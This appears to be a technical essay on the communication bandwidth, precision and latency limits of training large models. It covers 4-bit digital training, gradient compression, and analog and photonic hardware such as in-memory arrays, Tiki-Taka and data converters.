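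Large models can be trained with 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained in that format on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained in FP8, but did somewhat worse on coding. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit methods on two other models. The largest example is in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token.

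| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Increase in loss from 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% (against BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% (against BF16) |
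| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion per token | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average (against BF16) |

The last figure is less direct than the others. Nvidia switched to BF16 at three points in the run, continued from each for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses, rather than training a second full model in BF16. A small difference in loss may not matter much in practice. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a smaller model in the same family to 8-bit arithmetic late in training improved the loss but not the scores on tasks.

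All these models kept some layers at higher precision, including roughly the last 15% of the network. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can make a poor method look good.

These runs did most of their arithmetic in 4 bits, but the devices exchanged some values at higher precision. In the 12-billion-parameter run, Nvidia used FP32 for the gradients summed across copies of the model and BF16 for the tensor-parallel sums. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) also used FP32 for summing gradients, while 4-bit multiplication made training about 20% faster than BF16. In the bandwidth formula, a shorter step with gradients of the same size increases the demand on the links.

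### Compressing what devices exchange

Sums cause particular trouble for small formats. The 8-bit format that ByteDance used has a maximum of 448, so if 128 devices each contribute a gradient of 10, every contribution fits but the total of 1,280 does not. Sums can also lose precision. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only even numbers, so adding 0.9 to a running total of 16 leaves it at 16. A device needs to round a single product only once before sending it, but in a ring all-reduce, every device may need to round the running total.

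The remedy is to send values in a small format and add them in a larger one. Instead of using a ring, each device sends its contribution to each part of the sum directly to the device responsible for that part, which adds the contributions in FP32 and sends out the result. Each device still receives 2(N − 1)/N values per weight, the minimum derived earlier, but the running total never has to fit into the small format.

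ByteDance uses this method to send gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which halves the traffic. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss curves were nearly identical. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AGoQ*, sent gradients in 8 bits. Their models of 7 and 8 billion parameters closely matched the loss of the uncompressed versions, while an earlier method that also did the sums in FP8 gave a clearly higher loss. But Lin, Huang and colleagues trained on only 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Agrusa and colleagues needed to tell good methods from bad ones.

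Cutting gradient traffic shortens training by a smaller proportion. In *GeoFP8*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced FP32 gradients with FP8 on 64 GPUs, which reduced gradient traffic by 75%. A 600-million-parameter model trained 10.8% faster with plain FP8, and 7.6% faster with a method that better preserved its task performance. The remaining time went on arithmetic, other communication and converting the gradients.

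Tensor parallelism offers larger savings at a higher price. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FP4Quant*, compressed the traffic of a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits on eight H100s:

| Compressed traffic | Loss (2.1505 without compression) | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 2.2306 | 1.40 times |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2.1525 | 1.01 times |

Compression raised the loss by 3.7% for tensor parallelism but by only 0.1% for pipeline parallelism, where there was little time to save. Part of the difference may arise because tensor parallelism has to sum values across devices. More frequent rounding may also contribute, since tensor parallelism sends data in every layer and pipeline parallelism only between stages.

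Values that devices only copy should be easier to compress than sums. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports that a 671-billion-parameter model with 4-bit activations and communication learned about as well as one trained in FP8. However, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, devices that gather weights in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, need one version grouped by rows and another grouped by columns, so the traffic is half that of BF16 instead of a quarter. MXFP8, an 8-bit format, also requires both versions, and Nvidia's software still sends the weights in BF16 when training with it.

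### Do noisy cores need fewer bits?

All these experiments ran on digital GPUs. Noise in an analog core's output limits its number of effective bits, which are the bits that carry information despite the noise. Sending many more bits than that seems wasteful.

If the noise in an output has a typical size (standard deviation) of one unit, rounding the output to the nearest whole unit increases the total noise by only about 4%. For a single value, finer digits would therefore add traffic but almost no information.

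If 128 devices average their gradients and their errors are independent, most of the noise cancels. The average is about 11 times less noisy than each device's gradient, which adds 3.5 bits of precision. With 8 effective bits per device, each device could send its gradients in about 8 bits but would need to receive the average in 11 or 12. This would save somewhat less than half the bits that BF16 uses.

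This estimate assumes that errors average out to zero. If every device tends to err in the same direction, adding more devices does not remove the bias. Agrusa and colleagues cite evidence that bias in the gradients can build up over a long run. Digital systems can avoid it with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. An analog circuit may have consistent errors that need a different correction.

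Range is a separate problem, because effective bits describe precision on one fixed scale and gradients vary enormously in size. Wang and colleagues found that a single scale distorts the smaller components of a gradient more than the larger ones. Analog devices would probably need shared scale factors like those in NVFP4, which would take some extra bits.

The possible savings are also modest compared with the possible changes in speed. In the earlier example, an 8-bit device that was ten times faster still needed five times the bandwidth.

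### Latency and the largest possible runs

Latency is the delay before even the smallest message arrives. A message over InfiniBand, a common network for linking servers, takes about a microsecond, and Meta reports delays of up to tens of microseconds across its network. These delays hardly matter today, because one matrix multiplication in a large run typically keeps a GPU busy for 1 to 10 milliseconds. They could matter for much larger runs, which need more steps in the same number of months.

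Epoch AI calculated the size at which latency would make a training run impossible. Layers have to run in order, and its simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, each followed by communication. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds each time, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can have about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 operations to train. Adding devices can't raise this limit, because the delays occur one after another.

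Faster cores would raise the limit on model size and training compute only a little. The 9-microsecond delay consists of the network delay and the shortest time a GPU needs to complete a matrix multiplication, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. If a photonic processor eliminated the multiplication time, the total delay would halve. The largest model could then have twice as many parameters and take four times as much compute to train, about 8 × 10^31 operations. Raising the limit further would require a faster network, fewer layers or larger batches.

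Bandwidth becomes a problem much earlier. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s and found that devices began to lose a substantial share of their time to moving data in runs of about 2 × 10^28 operations. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI expected the industry to reach runs of that size in around three years.

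The largest runs have since come closer to the 2024 limit. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. If 100,000 of them each sustained a quadrillion operations per second, two and a half times the speed of Meta's H100s, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in three months. That is about 1/25 of the limit.

The limit has probably moved too. The simulations assumed groups of eight GPUs joined by NVLink, with slower links between groups, whereas a Blackwell rack joins 72 GPUs with NVLink twice as fast as the H100's. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated a cluster in which any number of H100s could communicate at NVLink speed, the limit rose to 4 × 10^29. Blackwell's faster arithmetic tends to lower the limit, so the new value is hard to estimate without another simulation.

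Changes to the training method could matter more than either. Larger batches, for instance, would mean fewer steps and so fewer exchanges of gradients. Epoch AI's limit for efficient training on unchanged H100s rose to about 3 × 10^30 when it assumed that batches could grow with the amount of training data as fast as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024.

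## Training in analog memory arrays

The bandwidth estimates so far have treated an analog device as a GPU with a different speed, memory or precision. But an analog memory array can also update its weights without calculating a list of gradients, so it isn't obvious what copies of a model would send one another in data parallelism.

### One array for all three calculations

In the earlier example, two cells with conductances of 2 and 3 received voltages of 1 and 2, and their currents added up to 8. Suppose a second output wire has cells with conductances of 1 and 4. The same voltages produce a current of 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 on that wire. Computing both currents is the forward pass of a layer with two inputs and two outputs.

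For the backward pass, the circuit uses the same cells but applies the error signals, say 0.5 and 0.1, to the output wires and reads the currents on the input wires. The current is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 on the first input wire and 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.9 on the second. Multiplying these sums by the slope of the nonlinear function gives the error signal for the previous layer. According to AIHWKit's *Analog AI*, a guide to IBM's simulation toolkit, circuits at the edge of the array also have to store the layer's inputs from the forward pass, because the update needs them.

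For a single token, a weight's gradient is its input times the error at its output. With inputs of 1 and 2 and errors of 0.5 and 0.1, the four gradients are 1 × 0.5, 2 × 0.5, 1 × 0.1 and 2 × 0.1. This grid of products is called an outer product. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 cells has 16.8 million gradients per token, all computed from 8,192 numbers (4,096 inputs and 4,096 errors).

In *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, Gokmen and Vlasov (2016) proposed a way to apply all these changes at once. Circuits turn each input into a random series of pulses on a row, and each error into a random series of pulses on a column, with more pulses for larger numbers. Each pulse carries half the voltage needed to change a cell, so the cell's conductance moves by one small step only when pulses on its row and column coincide. If the input is 0.5 and the error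 is 0.4, the row carries a pulse in about five of ten time slots and the column in about four, so on average they coincide in two. With steps of 0.001, the weight changes by about 0.002, in a direction set by the polarity of the pulses. Gokmen and Vlasov estimated that updating the whole array would take 20 nanoseconds.

With a batch of many tokens, the array applies one outer product after another. According to *On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* (2024), the work of an update grows with the width of the matrix instead of its square. But the batch's gradient exists only as the total change in the conductances, so an all-reduce has no numbers to add up.

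The earlier counts for tensor and pipeline parallelism still apply, but very fast arrays might not need data parallelism. Gokmen and Vlasov estimated that a forward or backward pass through an array would take 80 nanoseconds. At that speed, about 24,000 arrays holding one copy of Llama 3.1 405B could process a batch of 16.8 million tokens in 3 seconds, which is half of Meta's step time. With only one copy, there would be no gradients to exchange between copies.

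This assumes that every array is always busy and that attention and communication take no extra time. Gokmen and Vlasov's figures are design estimates for a device they were proposing. If the arrays were slower or the developer wanted to finish sooner, the run would need several copies.

### Forming the gradient digitally

The most direct solution is to calculate the gradient in digital logic and then write the weight change to the array. In *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026), Wu, Gokmen and colleagues use a mixed-precision scheme of this kind, building on 2020 work by Nandakumar and colleagues. The array does the forward and backward multiplications. Digital circuits then multiply the activations by the errors, sum the products over the batch and run an optimizer such as Adam.

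The change the optimizer produces is often smaller than the smallest step a cell can take, so a digital buffer adds up successive changes. Suppose the smallest step is 0.001 and the optimizer produces a change of 0.0004 three times in a row. The buffer reaches 0.0012, and the controller sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.0002 in the buffer. The controller doesn't check how far the cell moved.

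In this scheme the gradient is an ordinary list with one number per weight, so the copies need the same all-reduce as GPUs and exchange the same number of values. They could send fewer bits if they divided the optimizer state among themselves, because the second half of the all-reduce could then distribute pulse counts instead of new weights. In one test, Wu and colleagues capped these counts at 31 in either direction, so each fits in 6 bits.

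Computing gradients digitally limits how much analog arrays can speed up training. Forming the gradients is one of three equally large calculations for each matrix. If digital logic as fast as a GPU's does this calculation, the arithmetic becomes at most three times faster even with instantaneous analog multiplication, so shorter steps can at most triple the bandwidth demand. The digital memory must also hold the buffer and Adam's two averages, which at 4 bytes each take 12 bytes per weight, compared with 16 bytes for everything in the common digital arrangement.

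Wu and colleagues accept these drawbacks because gradients are unusually sensitive to errors. Different tokens' contributions to a gradient largely cancel. If two of them are 10.0 and −9.9, the sum is only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either can erase it. In a small digital Transformer trained on Shakespeare, 8-bit weights or activations barely affected the loss, but 8-bit gradients and error signals ruined training. AGoQ and GeoFP8 sent gradients in 8 bits without this failure, so 8 bits can be enough with suitable scaling.

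### Exchanging activations and errors

Copies could instead send each other the two vectors that produce each outer product, and every copy could apply all the updates itself. Xie, Ho and colleagues developed this method for digital machines in *Distributed Machine Learning via Sufficient Factor Broadcasting* (2015), and called the vectors sufficient factors because they are enough to reconstruct the update.

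For a square layer of width d, each token has d activations and d errors. When many copies exchange these factors for a total batch of B tokens, each copy receives about 2dB values. An all-reduce delivers about 2d² values to each copy regardless of batch size, so exchanging factors reduces traffic only if B is smaller than d.

| Tokens per batch | Values received with factors (d = 16,384) | Compared with an all-reduce |
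|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 34 million | 1/16 |
| 16,384 | 537 million | Equal |
| 1,048,576 | 34 billion | 64 times |
| 16,777,216 | 550 billion | 1,024 times |

The last row uses the batch size of the Llama run. At 2 bytes per value, a 50 GB/s link would take 22 seconds to deliver the factors for a single matrix, while Meta's whole training step took 6.2 seconds. Llama's feed-forward matrices, which are not square, have a similar break-even point of about 25,000 tokens.

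Xie and colleagues worked in very different conditions: one of their models had a matrix of 325,000 by 20,000 weights, and their 12 machines processed about 100 samples each per step. For that matrix, exchanging factors would break even with an all-reduce at about 37,700 samples per step, and they used about 1,200. For matrices with 5 to 10 billion entries, their method trained three to four times faster than exchanging full matrices through a server.

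A large all-reduce moves relatively little data because devices can add gradients together on the way. They can't combine factors from different tokens like this without first forming the gradient, so each copy receives 2d values per token at any batch size. Smaller batches therefore don't reduce the total factor traffic of a training run. They only increase the all-reduce traffic per token, because its 2d² values then cover fewer tokens.

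Analog arrays would remove one step of the method, though the links would still be far too slow. Xie and colleagues' machines had to rebuild the update matrices from the factors, whereas an array could apply each pair of vectors in 20 nanoseconds, or 16.8 million pairs in about a third of a second.

### Unequal cells and Tiki-Taka

A third possibility is to accumulate the gradient in an array and then read it out. IBM researchers developed a way to do this for a different purpose, to deal with real cells' unequal responses to upward and downward pulses.

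Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, describe what happens to a weight w with gradient g and step size η:

**new weight = w − ηg × F(w) − η|g| × G(w)**

F is the average of the cell's upward and downward responses, relative to the intended step. G is half the amount by which the downward response exceeds the upward one. In an ideal cell, F is 1 and G is 0, which leaves the normal update rule. If the two responses are unequal, the last term has the same sign whether the gradient is positive or negative.

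This is a particular problem near the end of training. At a good solution, the gradients of different examples average to zero, but their absolute values do not. The last term therefore keeps pushing the weight toward its symmetry point, the value at which upward and downward steps are equal. In a simulated network that classified handwritten digits, plain in-array updates gave an error rate of about 15% when the cells' upward and downward steps were strongly unequal, compared with 2.0% for digital training.

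Gokmen and Haensch's solution, Tiki-Taka, uses two arrays, A and C, which together represent the weights. Array A receives the outer-product updates, and its symmetry points are set to represent zero. Random gradients tend to pull A back to zero, but a consistent gradient moves it away from zero. The circuit periodically reads one column of A and adds a multiple of it to the same column of C, so C changes slowly and mostly in the right direction. In the same simulation, the error fell to about 2%.

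Later versions of the algorithm work with less precise cells. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023) describes one that adds the readings from A to a digital matrix, H, and sends a pulse to C only when a total in H passes a threshold. According to *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026), the original algorithm needed cells with about 1,000 distinguishable states, while this version can work with tens.

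That still leaves errors in the reference value that the circuit subtracts from each reading. If the accumulated gradient is 1 and the reference error is 5, the reading is 6. The next version, c-TTv2, regularly reverses the sign of the updates to A. The reading is then −1 + 5 = 4, and the circuit reverses its sign to get −4. The two readings add up to 2, twice the gradient, so the error cancels out. The newest version, AGAD, also uses a running average of A's recent values as the reference, which makes learning faster.

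Because the readings from A are numbers, copies of a model could sum them with an all-reduce. The traffic would depend on how often they did so. If an array with 4,096 columns reads one column after every token, it takes 4,096 tokens to read them all. In the Llama run, each copy processed 131,072 tokens per step, enough to read the whole array 32 times. Summing every reading across copies would take 32 times as much traffic as one all-reduce of the gradients.

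Reading one column every 32 tokens would reduce the traffic to that of digital training. But Gokmen and Haensch warn against waiting too long between readings, because random updates gradually erase older gradients from A. With the digital matrix H, each copy could instead read A often, add up the readings locally and exchange the totals once per step. Each device would then receive just under two values per weight, as in digital training. This extension to several copies is an inference, since Gokmen and Haensch simulated only one copy.

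Tiki-Taka also needs much less digital arithmetic than the mixed-precision scheme. According to *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), its additional digital work grows with the length of the input vector and often happens only periodically. A device using Tiki-Taka could therefore finish each step much faster than one that computes its gradients digitally, and so need more bandwidth.

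### Why copies drift apart

Digital copies that start with the same weights and make the same updates stay identical, but analog copies diverge even if they receive the same pulses, because their cells respond differently. In Gokmen and Haensch's simulated cells, an upward pulse changes a weight w by 0.001 × (1 − sw) and a downward pulse by 0.001 × (1 + sw), where s varies from cell to cell with an average of 1.66 and a standard deviation of 25%.

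Suppose two copies of a weight start at 0.3, one in a cell with an s of 1.66 and the other in a cell with an s 25% lower. Both receive alternating upward and downward pulses, 100 of each, which should leave them unchanged. Instead, the first weight falls to about 0.215 and the second to about 0.234. Real cells would differ further because the basic step size also varies between cells and from pulse to pulse.

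With a single copy, training can compensate for some of these errors. The next forward and backward passes use the actual conductances, so the next gradient reflects any error that affects the loss. For this reason, Wu and colleagues do not check individual writes.

This feedback is much weaker when 128 copies share an average gradient. An error in one copy has only 1/128 of its usual effect on the average, and the correction goes to all the copies, including those that didn't need it. The average gradient can keep the copies as a group near a good solution, but it does little to reduce the differences between them.

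To resynchronize, the copies would have to read out their weights, average them with an all-reduce and write the result back. This would take as much traffic as one exchange of gradients, or 6.3 billion values per device with the Llama run's split. Resynchronizing every 100 steps would add 1% to the data-parallel traffic, and doing so after every step would double it.

Reading and writing weights accurately may be harder than sending the data. In Gokmen and Haensch's simulations, each output of an array has noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, about a tenth of the largest possible weight. Averaging about 100 readings of each weight would reduce this to 0.006. At 80 nanoseconds per column, those readings take 33 milliseconds for an array of 4,096 columns, which is short compared with Meta's step. Writing is less predictable, because the correction has to be written to the same cells that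 caused the drift. Checking each write and correcting it with more pulses would help, but Wu and colleagues note that this takes more time and energy.

### Training experiments so far

Most analog training experiments are simulations. Gokmen and Vlasov used one in 2016 to find out what properties an array's cells would need. Their simulated network had about 235,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. To keep its error within 0.3 percentage points of the digital result, the cells' upward and downward steps had to match within 5%. Other differences between cells mattered much less. But when all the imperfections were set to their individual limits at once, the error rose from 2.0% to 5.0%.

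Researchers soon simulated larger networks. *Training large-scale ANNs on simulated resistive crossbar arrays* (2019) reports training AlexNet, an image classifier with more than 60 million weights, on 1.2 million images. Many later studies returned to small networks to test new cells. *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators*, for example, simulated a network of 203,264 cells of ReRAM (or RRAM), a memory whose cells change resistance when they receive a voltage pulse. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) used several arrays together to compensate for cells with few conductance states, including in a simulated language model.

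Wu and colleagues simulated language models with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters, using measurements of ECRAM, a memory whose conductance changes through an electrochemical reaction. The largest model processed 2.4 billion tokens. At three model sizes, analog training gave losses of 6.61, 5.62 and 4.87, compared with 6.35, 5.30 and 4.55 for digital training. The earlier mixed-precision method gave losses of about 10.8, no better than guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens.

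Models trained with the new method clearly learn, but their loss was higher than with digital training, by a margin that grew from 4% to 7% as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues ran each of the main experiments only once, so the trend is uncertain. They also assumed 16-bit converters at the input and 9-bit converters at the output, but did not model the converters' energy use or speed.

IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* also describes a gap for larger networks trained with c-TTv2 and AGAD. Gokmen, who leads the work, says there, "We still don't understand why we have that gap." The theory is further along for simpler cases. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) shows that plain in-array updates leave a lasting error and that Tiki-Taka can remove it. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal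 Resistive Elements* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of cell responses.

Physical experiments are much smaller. Wu and colleagues list 34 training experiments in which analog arrays held all of a network's weight matrices, but only 11 of them used physical hardware. The largest of those 11, by Ambrogio and colleagues in 2018, had about 205,000 weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about two million times as many. The list's two physical experiments from 2025 had 16 and 900 weights. Even these experiments could use an ordinary computer for tasks like calculating gradients or controlling the pulses.

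Lee and colleagues built the first hardware implementation of AGAD, on an RRAM array. They showed that the updates worked in both directions despite differences between cells and errors in the reference values. In an array-level test, they transferred a pattern of target weights to the array and reached a loss of 0.005. This tested the update mechanism and did not involve training a language model or an image classifier.

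| Experiment | Cells | Task | Result | Hardware or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gokmen and Vlasov | Proposed resistive cells | Digits, 235,000 weights | At most 2.3% error with tight tolerances (2.0% digitally) | Simulation |
| Gokmen and Haensch | Strongly unequal resistive cells | Digits, 235,000 weights | About 2% error with Tiki-Taka, 15% without | Simulation |
| Wu and colleagues | ECRAM | Language, up to 123.6 million parameters | Higher loss than digital training at every size | Simulation based on measured cells |
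| Lee and colleagues | RRAM | Transfer of target weights | Loss of 0.005 | Hardware |

### Adapting trained models for analog inference

Research on analog inference covers much larger language models. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that inference is the main target for in-memory computing because developers train a model rarely but run it constantly. At scale, inference can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost. The weights also stay fixed during inference, so the cells don't have to withstand constant small changes.

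*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) adapted existing models, including Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to tolerate the noise and limited precision of analog hardware. The adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The work used training to prepare models for analog chips, so it is not evidence that analog chips could train such models themselves.

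*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the analog weights unchanged, because reprogramming the cells takes a lot of time and energy. The method instead trains small additional matrices, called adapters, which run on digital processors beside the arrays. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters contain about 42 million parameters, or about 0.52% as many as the model. Li and colleagues simulated the analog noise and did all the training on a single GPU, so there was no traffic between devices. If several GPUs shared the work through data parallelism, they would need to exchange gradients only for the adapter parameters instead of for all 8 billion weights.

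## Where analog and photonic signals become digital

In all the methods described so far for combining analog copies, devices send one another digital numbers. Whether real hardware would do so depends on where it converts its voltages, currents or light into bits. Most analog and photonic processors built so far make this conversion inside the package, after every matrix multiplication.

### From memory to light and back

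PACE, a photonic processor from Lightelligence, multiplies vectors of 64 numbers by a 64-by-64 matrix. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* describes the path of each value, which begins as bits in the chip's ordinary memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the bits into a voltage, which crosses a tiny metal bump from the electronic chip to the photonic chip attached to it. There, a modulator sets the brightness of a beam of light. The 64 beams pass through the optical matrix, which multiplies them by the weights and adds up the products. Photodetectors turn the resulting light into currents, which cross back to the electronic chip. An amplifier strengthens the currents, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns them back into bits.

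Light takes about 150 picoseconds to get through the matrix, only about a twentieth of the full cycle. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by the company's own staff, gives the full cycle as 3 nanoseconds.

PACE solves optimization problems by feeding its output back in as the next input, in a loop that is partly electronic. Dumé (2025) explains in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the chip electronically compares each result with an 8-bit threshold before the next pass begins.

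IBM's chip with 64 analog memory arrays works in a similar way, but with currents instead of light. Each array takes 8-bit inputs and produces 8-bit outputs. According to IBM Research, a small digital unit beside each array handles scaling and simple nonlinear functions, while a larger one in the middle of the chip does more complex operations. The network between the arrays is digital, so a value sent even to a neighboring array is already in the form it would need to leave the chip.

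### Where other systems convert

Lightmatter's photonic processor has run the widest range of AI models. Its package contains four photonic cores, each 128 by 128. Each block of numbers shares a scale factor, which helps the processor represent a wider range of values, much as in NVFP4. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* also describes how to get more precision from the ADC by amplifying the signal first. For example, an ADC that can distinguish only whole numbers would read a result of 0.4 as 0. Amplified eight times, the result is 3.2, which the ADC reads as 3, and digital logic then divides by 8 to get 0.375. However, amplification may push the largest results beyond the ADC's range.

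The processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, none of them retrained for the hardware. According to Liu, Hua and colleagues, a version of ResNet reached 97.8% of its usual accuracy on CIFAR-10. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports a lower figure for natural-language questions, with accuracy just under 30% of a conventional processor's. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena who was not involved, says in the article that Lightmatter has not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation.

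Lightmatter put the processor on a standard PCIe card, which plugs into a server, so data enters and leaves the package over an ordinary digital connection. A server with two Intel processors holds up to eight of these cards.

Microsoft's analog optical computer converts its signals to digital much later. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which 16 tiny LEDs shine through a grid of adjustable pixels onto 16 photodetectors. The grid holds 256 weights with 9-bit precision. Analog electronics apply a nonlinear function to the detectors' signals and drive the LEDs again. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. An ADC reads the signals only after they settle, which takes about nine passes.

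The loop suits equilibrium models, neural networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the output stops changing. Kalinin and colleagues used the loop to classify small images and fit curves, but trained the models digitally. For image classification, the digital layers before and after the loop had about 12,700 weights, compared with 256 in the loop itself. A larger version with 4,096 weights ran 16 separate models one after another.

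The MIT chip described earlier also avoids digital steps between its layers and is one of the few photonic systems that have trained a model in place. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports another, a lithium niobate photonic core trained to classify images of 112 by 112 pixels.

Not all newer hardware has moved toward later conversion. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted system with nine inputs and three outputs. Larger matrices need many passes, and digital electronics add up the partial results. An Ethernet cable connects the system to its host computer.

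| System | Size | Precision | What it ran | Where signals become digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's chip | 64 arrays, 256 × 256 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | Image classification | At the edge of each array |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits on average | Optimization problems | After every multiplication |
| Lightmatter's processor | Four cores, 128 × 128 | 16-bit numbers with shared scales | ResNet, BERT, Atari games | After every multiplication |
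| Meyer and colleagues' system | 9 × 3 | 11% error after averaging four readings | MNIST (98.1%), CIFAR-10 (72.0%) | After every multiplication |
| Microsoft's computer | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | Small images, curves, optimization | After the loop settles |
| MIT chip | Three layers | – | Classification, including training | After the last layer |

### What converters cost

Designers have a strong reason to convert signals less often inside a device, because converters can use much of its power. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Straightforward data transfer in a blockwise dataflow for an analog RRAM-based CIM*, cite analog designs in which 8-bit ADCs use up to 61% of the power and even 2-bit DACs use up to 24%.

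Higher precision also makes conversion slower. A ramp ADC, a simple and compact type, compares the signal with a reference voltage that rises one level at a time. It needs 16 clock cycles for 4 bits and 128 for 7 bits. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an array with ADCs of this type. At the array's top speed of 200 million cycles per second, a 7-bit conversion would take 640 nanoseconds. Its columns share the reference voltages, which reduces the extra area for the ADCs to 3% of the array, compared with 27% in an earlier design. Other types of ADC can be faster but may take up more space.

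Larger matrices allow more arithmetic per conversion. Meyer and colleagues' chip does 27 multiply-accumulates for every 12 values converted (nine inputs and three outputs), or about two per conversion. A 128-by-128 core does 64 per conversion. Meyer and colleagues project that their prototype would achieve 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt, with converters and amplifiers using most of the energy. Lightmatter's processor achieves about 0.8, and Nvidia's H200 GPU about 5.7 at its peak 8-bit speed. The designers of Microsoft's computer estimate that a much larger version could reach about 500, partly because it converts signals so rarely.

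Converting only the values that leave the device takes far less power. In the Llama run, each device exchanged 118 billion values for tensor parallelism in a step of 6.2 seconds, or about 19 billion per second. In the supplement to their paper, Kalinin and colleagues cite a 7-bit ADC that makes 150 million conversions per second using 133 microwatts. About 130 of these ADCs could handle the Llama traffic, using 17 milliwatts in total. The DACs at the receiving end and any increase in precision would add to this, but an H100 uses around 700 watts.

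A device built from arrays with 256 rows, with one conversion for every 256 multiply-accumulates, would make about 40 conversions internally for each value it sent to another device. Removing the converters at the chip's edge would therefore save very little, but removing those between arrays could save a lot.

### Eight bits in one pulse

An analog link could send an 8-bit value as a single pulse with one of 256 brightness levels. Digital optical links normally use only two or four levels, so each pulse carries one or two bits and the same value takes several pulses.

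The difficulty with using more levels is noise. Engineers describe it with the signal-to-noise ratio, usually in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a factor of ten in power. An ideal n-bit signal needs

**signal-to-noise ratio = 6.02n + 1.76 dB**

This is the ratio of a full-range sine wave to the error from rounding it to n bits. Each extra bit halves the spacing between levels, so the noise must be half as large. That is a quarter of the power, or 6.02 dB less. The formula gives 49.9 dB for 8 bits and 13.8 dB for 2 bits, a difference of 36.1 dB, which is a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000, in power.

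This comparison slightly overstates the analog link's disadvantage, because a digital receiver has to pick the right level nearly every time, and at 13.8 dB it would misread about one pulse in sixteen. Raising the signal-to-noise ratio about fivefold reduces the error rate to about one in 20,000, which error correction can handle. The analog pulse then needs about 800 times, rather than 4,000 times, the signal-to-noise ratio of the digital one.

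How much extra light that takes depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes mostly from the receiver's amplifier, 28 times as much light is enough, because the electrical signal power grows with the square of the brightness. If it comes mostly from random variation in the light itself, the pulse needs the full 800 times as much. The digital link has to send four pulses, so it uses between 1/7 and 1/200 as much light in total, and its 8 bits arrive exactly as sent.

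High precision is hard to achieve in practice. A single reading from Meyer and colleagues' processor has an error of 19.4%, or about 2 effective bits by the formula above. Averaging four readings reduces the error to 10.9%, or about 3 bits. With more averaging, the error levels off near 3%, or just under 5 bits, mainly because the weights are slightly wrong. Microsoft's planned larger computer would need about 13 times as much light at its detectors for an 8-bit readout as for the passes around the loop, even though the readout is 20 times slower. The loop can tolerate noise because each pass pulls the signals back toward the same final state.

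### What bits make possible

Like a logic gate, a digital receiver restores each signal to a definite level before passing it on. An analog relay can restore a signal's strength, but it amplifies the noise too.

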